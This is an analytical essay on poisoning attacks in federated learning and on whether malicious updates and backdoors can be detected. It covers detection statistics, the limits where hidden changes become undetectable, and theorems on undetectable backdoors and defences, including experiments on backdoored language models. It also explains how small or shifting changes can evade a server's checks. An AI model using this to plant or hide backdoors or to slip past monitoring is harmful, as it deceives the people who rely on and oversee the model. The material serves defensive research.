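| 2021 attack | 12.7 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 32.7 |

DSTrust clearly failed against one attack. The other three raised the error rate on evenly split data by only two to six percentage points compared with no attack. Guo and colleagues conclude that the threat remains even when defenders understand how the attack adjusts its updates and add measures to counter it.

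The results support that conclusion for these two measures, but they are little evidence of what a fully informed defender could do. On evenly split data, the first three enhanced attacks produced error rates of 11.5%, 57.6% and 15.5% under ordinary FLTrust, which uses no knowledge of the attack. DSTrust did slightly worse against two of them and slightly better against the third. A defender who used full knowledge of the method would at least try the 30 possible starts.

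### Did the secrecy make any difference?

None of the experiments varied whether the defender knew the start. A direct test would run the same attack against a defender who knows the start and one who doesn't, and give both a detector that can use the information. The defences that Guo and colleagues tested, including DSTrust, have no step that uses the start, so they would have produced the same results if the attacker had announced it in advance.

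Other results suggest that much of the attack's success comes from its disguise, the adjustments that make a malicious update look ordinary. Guo and colleagues tested the attack with one part of the disguise removed at a time. Under Multi-Krum, with evenly split Fashion-MNIST data, the full enhanced sign-flipping attack raised the error rate to 76.4%, compared with 21.9% when one part was missing and 11.8% when another was. All three versions used a random start. Against some other defences, removing a part made the attack stronger. Under the median, for example, the error rate rose from 52.3% to 89.8%.

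Guo and colleagues also built a version that chooses the least influential neurons. It still did more damage than the original attacks in 41 of 56 cases. The usual version, which favours influential neurons, beat this one in 41 of 56 cases too, so choosing influential neurons helps the attacker but isn't essential. This also weakens the first premise of the argument. A defender who watched only the most influential neurons could miss an attack that uses the least influential ones.

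One comparison included Neurotoxin, an attack that changes only parameters that honest clients have recently changed relatively little, so a server can predict which parameters it will target. On Fashion-MNIST, the enhanced attacks did more damage than versions adapted to Neurotoxin in 24 of 28 cases. Predictability can't explain the difference, because none of the defences tested tried to predict which parameters would be targeted. Neurotoxin was also at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it for backdoors, while Guo and colleagues used it to raise the general error rate.

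Guo and colleagues published their paper in March 2026. No one seems to have published an independent replication or a reply by October, but their code is public, and a test with a known start would require only a detector that can use that start.

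## Can a change be found without knowing where it starts?

A server that receives individual updates can search them for a change after they arrive, without predicting where it will be. A prior on the location would only shorten the search. How much the server can find without one is a question about weak signals in noisy data, which statisticians have studied for decades, mostly for other applications.

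### Defences that treat every place alike

If the server renumbered the model's parameters at random before combining the updates, the median and the trimmed mean would give the same values in a new order, because they apply the same formula to each parameter separately. The updates' lengths and the distances and angles between them wouldn't change, so Krum, norm clipping and FLTrust would treat every client as before.

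Secrecy about the location therefore can't be what defeats these defences.

A server can also search for the location and use it. In the earlier example, an update has 100,000 entries and a malicious client shifts 200 of them by two standard deviations. Suppose the update covers 500 neurons with 200 entries each, and the client has altered a single neuron. The server sums the squared differences from the honest average for each neuron of each client, which gives 25,000 subtotals for 50 clients. If it again accepts a 5% chance per round of accusing any honest client, the Bonferroni correction puts the threshold at about 4.6 standard deviations.

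With that threshold, the server would detect a shift of 0.68 about half the time. It could detect a shift of 0.56 if it knew the neuron in advance, but the shift would have to reach 2.6 if it looked only at whole updates. The search doesn't use the attacker's rule for choosing neurons, so it would work equally well against an unpublished rule. If the client spread the 200 entries evenly over ten neurons, each neuron's subtotal would rise by only four standard deviations, but the server would have ten chances to notice, and at least one subtotal would cross the threshold more than 95% of the time.

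### Counting entries that are slightly too large

Scattering the 200 entries over 200 different neurons would defeat this search, since each subtotal would rise by only 0.2 standard deviations. The server would then need a method that makes no assumption about how the changed entries are grouped.

Donoho and Jin developed such a method in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), based on a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether there are more significant results than chance would explain, and called this higher criticism.

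For an update with d entries, the server can count how many lie above a cut-off t. If an honest entry exceeds t with probability p, the excess in standard deviations is

excess(t) = (number of entries above t − d·p) / √(d·p·(1 − p))

When t is 3, an honest update has about 135 such entries, with a standard deviation of 11.6. About 32 of the 200 shifted entries exceed 3, which is 31 more than without the shift. The count therefore rises by 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for the sum of all squared entries. The next table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

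| Cut-off | Entries above it in an honest update | Extra entries from the shift | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 95 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 135 | 31 | 2.7 |
| 3.5 | 23 | 13 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

Donoho and Jin take the largest excess over a range of cut-offs, so the server doesn't need to know how large the shift is, how many entries are shifted or where they are. They found that the best cut-off for small shifts is about twice the shift, although most of the shifted entries lie below it. As the cut-off rises, honest entries above it become rare much faster than shifted ones, so the few shifted entries that remain stand out more. The factor of two applies to very long lists. With 100,000 entries and a shift of 2, the best cut-off is nearer 3.4 than 4.

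An excess of 2.7 helps the server but does not reliably identify a malicious client. If the server used a cut-off of 3 and excluded every client with an excess above three standard deviations, it would catch about two malicious updates in five, compared with one in nine when it applies the same threshold to whole updates. Taking the largest excess over many cut-offs also raises honest clients' scores, typically to about √(2·ln ln d) by Donoho and Jin's formula, or 2.2 for 100,000 entries. The example also assumes that the client shifts every entry upwards. If it shifted half of them downwards, the server would have to count entries below −3 as well, and the excess would fall to 1.9.

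### Where detection becomes impossible

Donoho and Jin also describe the point at which every method fails, which they call the detection boundary. They write the number of shifted entries as d^(1−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the shift as √(2r·ln d). As d grows, reliable detection is possible if r is greater than

- β − 1/2, when β is at most 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above 3/4

and impossible if r is smaller. The best conceivable test, which knows both the size of the shift and the number of shifted entries, has the same boundary as higher criticism.

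For 200 shifted entries among 100,000, β is 0.54 and the boundary is a shift of 0.96, so a shift of 2 is well above it. When fewer entries are changed, each can be shifted further and still go undetected. The boundary rises to 1.9 for 50 entries, 2.7 for ten and 4.8 for one.

These limits apply as the list grows indefinitely, and 100,000 entries is too few for them to be accurate. Shifting 200 entries by 1 is just above the boundary, but it raises the count by only about 0.6 standard deviations even at the best cut-off, which no server could distinguish from chance in a single update. An attacker who makes only small changes can therefore hide them for at least one round, even from a defender who knows everything about the attack except the 200 locations.

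### A path with an unknown beginning

The altered set in the attack by Guo and colleagues begins with one neuron in the first layer and continues through later layers, somewhat like a path. Arias-Castro, Candès and colleagues (2008), in *Searching for a trail of evidence in a maze*, asked when a test can detect a path through a network of noisy measurements.

The main example is a triangular grid of points. A path starts at the tip and moves one column to the right at each step, going either up or down. Normally the measurement at each point has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If there is an anomaly, the measurements along one unknown path have mean μ instead.

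A path of 1,025 points runs through a grid of about 525,000, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible paths, too many to check one by one. But paths share most of their points, so Arias-Castro and colleagues could calculate the average evidence over all paths column by column, with work proportional to the number of points in the grid. In their simulations, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, this test detected 95% of randomly chosen paths when μ was only 0.37. This test requires μ to be known. Looking for the path with the largest sum doesn't, but it needed a μ of 0.46 to detect as many. For paths of 4,097 points, the required values of μ fell to 0.26 and 0.36.

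The number of possible groups of neurons does not by itself show that a search is hopeless. If the groups overlap in a regular way, the server can reuse work from one group when checking others.

Arias-Castro and colleagues also compared a random path with the path that is hardest to detect. If every path is equally likely, the smallest detectable μ is proportional to m^(−1/4), where m is the length of the path. For the hardest path, their test needs a μ well above 1/√(ln m). For a path of 10,000 points, these values are 0.10 and 0.33, ignoring constants. A random path is easier to find because it usually stays near the middle of the grid, where the test can concentrate. Choosing uniformly at random therefore gives the defender the prior that all choices are equally likely, which a good test can use.

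The results above assume that the defender knows where the path starts. Arias-Castro and colleagues left the case of an unknown start open. *Thresholds For Detecting An Anomalous Path From Noisy Environments* (Chatterjee and Zeitouni, 2017) settled it for paths that cross a box from one side to the other. If the box has sides of length n, reliable detection is possible when μ is at least C/√(ln n), for some constant C, and impossible when μ is far below 1/(ln n·√(ln ln n)). These thresholds are the same as for a known start.

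The defender needs a different test when the start is unknown, because the earlier one gives each measurement a weight that falls with its distance from the start. Chatterjee and Zeitouni take each pair of points that a single path could connect, multiply their two measurements, and add up the products, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. Two raised measurements on the same path tend to give a positive product, wherever the path began. The simplest version of this test needs a stronger signal, of the order of (ln n)^(−1/4), but they recovered the original threshold by combining the test over several scales.

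These theorems contradict the general claim that nobody can detect a change without knowing where it starts. They don't give a figure for a real model, because they describe paths that grow without limit, while VGG-11 has only 11 layers. A neuron in an ordinary layer also connects to every neuron in the next one, not just to two neighbours, and the structure greatly affects detection. In a tree whose branches never meet again, Arias-Castro and colleagues found that μ has to be at least √(2·ln 2), about 1.18, for reliable detection, however long the path is.

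They also point out that a test may detect a path without identifying the points it visits. This is often enough for a server, which needs to know which client to exclude but not which neurons that client altered.

### Evidence from several rounds

*Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (2010) considers sensors that keep reporting while an unknown cluster grows among them, as in the early stages of an epidemic. It shows that such surveillance over time is a standard form of the problem. A server that trains with the same hospitals in every round is in a similar position.

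Suppose the malicious client shifts the same 200 entries by 2 in every round, and the honest noise is independent from round to round. The server averages each client's differences from the honest average over four rounds. Averaging halves the noise in every entry, so the shift is now four standard deviations instead of two. The total of the squared entries then rises by

200 · 4² / 447 = 7.2 standard deviations

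compared with 1.8 in a single round. The server still looks at one number for the whole update and has no idea where the change is, but it can hardly miss it. A count works even better. About three averaged entries of an honest client lie more than four standard deviations above the mean, while the malicious client has about 100 more.

The server has to average the entries before squaring them. If it instead added up the totals from four separate rounds, the signal would reach only 3.6, because the noise in the totals would also add up. Reaching 7.2 this way would take 16 rounds.

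*FedTrident* (2026) describes a working defence that collects evidence over time, for vehicles that jointly train a model to classify road conditions. It checks individual neurons for signs of poisoning in each round, and it excludes clients that persistently look malicious. However, like FL-Defender, it examines only the output layer, and it is designed to stop clients that relabel their training examples.

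### What honest variation takes away

The calculations so far assume that honest entries are independent of each other and from one round to the next, and that they follow a normal distribution the server knows. Real updates meet none of these conditions, and each violation helps an attacker.

Suppose that 0.2% of honest entries exceed 3, instead of the 0.135% that a normal distribution predicts. An honest update then has 200 such entries rather than the predicted 135, an excess of 5.6 standard deviations. This is twice the signal from the malicious client in the example, so a server that relied on the normal distribution would flag every client as malicious.

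*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that higher criticism requires a known distribution. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) mentions alternatives that assume only that the honest distribution is symmetric. A simple test of this kind would compare the number of entries above 3 with the number below −3. In the example, this test reduces the signal from 2.7 to 1.9 standard deviations, and the signal disappears if the client shifts as many entries down as up.

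Correlation between entries is also a difficulty. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) reports that the standard method does not perform well when noise is correlated, and offers a version that uses the correlations. In principle, correlations can help. For example, the server could subtract noise that was identical in every entry. But 100,000 entries have about five billion pairwise correlations, and a server with 50 clients can't estimate that many without strong assumptions about their pattern.

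Persistent differences between clients weaken evidence gathered over rounds the most. Suppose half the variance of honest entries comes from lasting differences in the clients' data and half is new in each round. Averaging over four rounds then reduces the variance from 1 to 0.625 instead of 0.25. The signal in the whole update rises from 1.8 to only 2.9 standard deviations, and it could not exceed 3.6 however many rounds the server averaged.

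A local search would be affected less. Under the same assumptions, if the server knew which 200 entries to add up, their signal would be 40 standard deviations in one round and approach 80 over many rounds. But neither more rounds nor a local search would distinguish an attacker from a hospital whose lasting differences are concentrated in a few neurons.

In 2022, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer knew of no defence against targeted poisoning that stayed effective with both uneven data and a large number of parameters. Both obstacles appear in these calculations, and neither depends on keeping the location secret. Secure aggregation is a more complete obstacle, because all the searches described here require a separate update from each client.

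### A larger secret, or one that moves

If 30 or 48 possible starts are too few, an attacker might choose from many more. There are about 2²⁰⁷⁶ ways to choose 200 entries from 100,000, compared with 2¹²⁸ keys for a typical cipher. But the change still raises the count of entries above 3 by 2.7 standard deviations. The server can therefore notice that something is wrong without finding the right set, whereas an enemy who can't find a cipher's key learns nothing.

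More freedom in choosing which entries to alter helps the attacker somewhat. Moving from one altered neuron to entries scattered anywhere raised the smallest shift that a server could detect in one round from 0.68 to about 2. But an attacker who picks at random from all possible sets of entries will mostly get weak ones, and restricting the choice to the most damaging sets makes the location easier to predict again.

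An attacker might instead change the secret location every round. Donoho and Jin mention a comparable case, in which someone hides messages in a few radio frequencies and switches to new ones at random, so that no single frequency looks clearly unusual. A listener can still test, in each period, whether too many frequencies are slightly too strong. If the location changes every round, the server can't average each entry over rounds before testing. Evidence from whole updates then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching 7.2 standard deviations takes 16 rounds instead of four.

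Pushing a neuron only now and then also has a drawback for the attacker, because honest clients have time to undo each push. Xie and colleagues found a related weakness in earlier attacks, whose malicious updates were inconsistent from round to round and partly cancelled each other out.

Keeping the location fixed and making each change smaller also weakens the attack. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the noise tenfold, so the shift in each round has to be below 0.096 to stay under the detection boundary of 0.96. Over those 100 rounds the shifts add up to at most 9.6, compared with 96 for shifts of 0.96 per round. If there were lasting differences between honest clients, the attacker could make considerably larger shifts, so heterogeneous data would probably protect such an attack better than any secret.

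### Secrets that provably hide a change

Some secrets do make a backdoor undetectable, in a precise sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a model. The company may return a backdoored model and keep a key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectability:

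- In the black-box kind, the customer can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. No efficient method finds even one input on which the backdoored model and the original one differ.
- In the white-box kind, the customer has the complete model, with every parameter. No efficient method can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

For the white-box kind, this means that every efficient test T satisfies

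|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model)| ≤ a negligible amount

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the security setting k increases.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that black-box undetectable backdoors are possible in any model if secure digital signatures exist. Their white-box theorems cover two much narrower cases. The first is random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last step of a model on randomly drawn features. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second is random networks with one hidden layer, where the proof assumes that a pattern planted in random data is hard to find. In both cases, the company follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

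*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for deep networks whose first layer reduces n input values to a much smaller number, m. No test, even one with unlimited computing power, can tell the backdoored model from a clean one by a margin greater than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such inputs efficiently. These results require the first layer to be a random matrix with normally distributed entries that training never changes. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the input values must be whole numbers from a limited range.

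No such theorem covers the image networks that researchers use to test federated learning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box theorems from 2022 need parameters from a known random distribution, which trained models don't have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for modern networks but doesn't fully prove that it is white-box undetectable. It says that such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained parameters, which is an open problem. Without that description, defenders can't set a reliable threshold for detecting altered parameters, and attackers can't prove that altered parameters look honest.

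### Why a randomly chosen neuron carries no such guarantee

The cryptographic theorems require that no efficient test, or in the stronger case no test at all, can distinguish the backdoored model from a fresh draw from the distribution of honest models. Picking a neuron at random and changing it by a noticeable amount does not achieve this. The update contains too many large entries wherever the neuron is, and a test that ignores location can find them.

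The theorems also require a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, and trying 30 or 48 possible starts isn't one.

A malicious client is also in a much weaker position than the company in these theorems. The company draws the random numbers, does all the training and shows the customer only the result. In federated learning, the server normally draws the initial parameters, honest clients contribute most of the updates, and the server may see every update the malicious client sends. Bogdanov and colleagues hide their backdoor in a layer that training never changes. A client that altered this layer would be immediately recognizable as malicious, because every honest update has zeros there.

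Donoho and Jin's boundary gives the closest thing to a guarantee that a change in random places will go undetected. If the noise is independent and normal, and the shift falls below the boundary for the number of changed entries, the changed update becomes indistinguishable from an honest one as the total number of entries grows, even for a defender with unlimited computing power. But this guarantee depends as much on the change being small as on its location being random. It also covers only one update at a time and requires the changed entries to be scattered over the whole list, so it doesn't apply to a set of entries determined by one of 30 starting points.

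### Catching a backdoor when someone uses it

Undetectable backdoors rule out one kind of defence, the inspection of a model before use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can instead recognise the input that activates the backdoor (the trigger) when it arrives. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
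2. Chance draws the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the trigger a different label but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible, because either of the two functions could equally well be the original. The random draw breaks this symmetry, so here randomness gives the defender a chance.

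The result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − c · VC dimension · ε)

where c stays within fixed limits. The defender can win almost always if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million is easy to recognise in this sense, while one that affects one input in a thousand may not be. The defender repeatedly learns from small samples of the model's own labels, predicts the label of the suspicious input each time, and takes a vote.

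With limited computing power, defence is possible for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and for some that may not be. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so they have no general guarantee of an efficient defence. The theorem assumes an attacker who can rewrite the function in any way, which is more than a few malicious clients could normally do.

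Clients that only poison their data are less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the triggers, the defender can run the same training to recognise them too, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an attack whose secret was a single position in the input became more effective and easier to reconstruct at the same rate. When the secret was cryptographically hard to learn, both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance.

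Kaneko's proof excludes attackers who change parameters directly, so it doesn't settle the question for model poisoning. The proof also concerns the rule that identifies triggers, which a defender who has never seen a trigger can't apply.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect anything. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs that are there without anyone needing to see them.

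A user can get reliable answers from a program that adds numbers modulo n, wrapping around as on a clock, even if it is wrong for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two answers. Each of the three requests looks random, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if someone has deliberately corrupted the answer for that x and y.

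Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can remove backdoors from some machine-learning models. One method produces a complete clean model if the true labels are close to a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Others correct the model's answers one input at a time, and work if the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The corrected output is guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and to be reasonably accurate on average.

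These methods only send inputs to the finished model and read its outputs, so they would work under secure aggregation, whichever neurons an attacker has changed and however well the attacker has hidden the changes. Their assumptions concern the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control. But those assumptions are demanding, and there is little reason to expect the presence of a tumour to be close to a linear function of a scan's pixel brightness.
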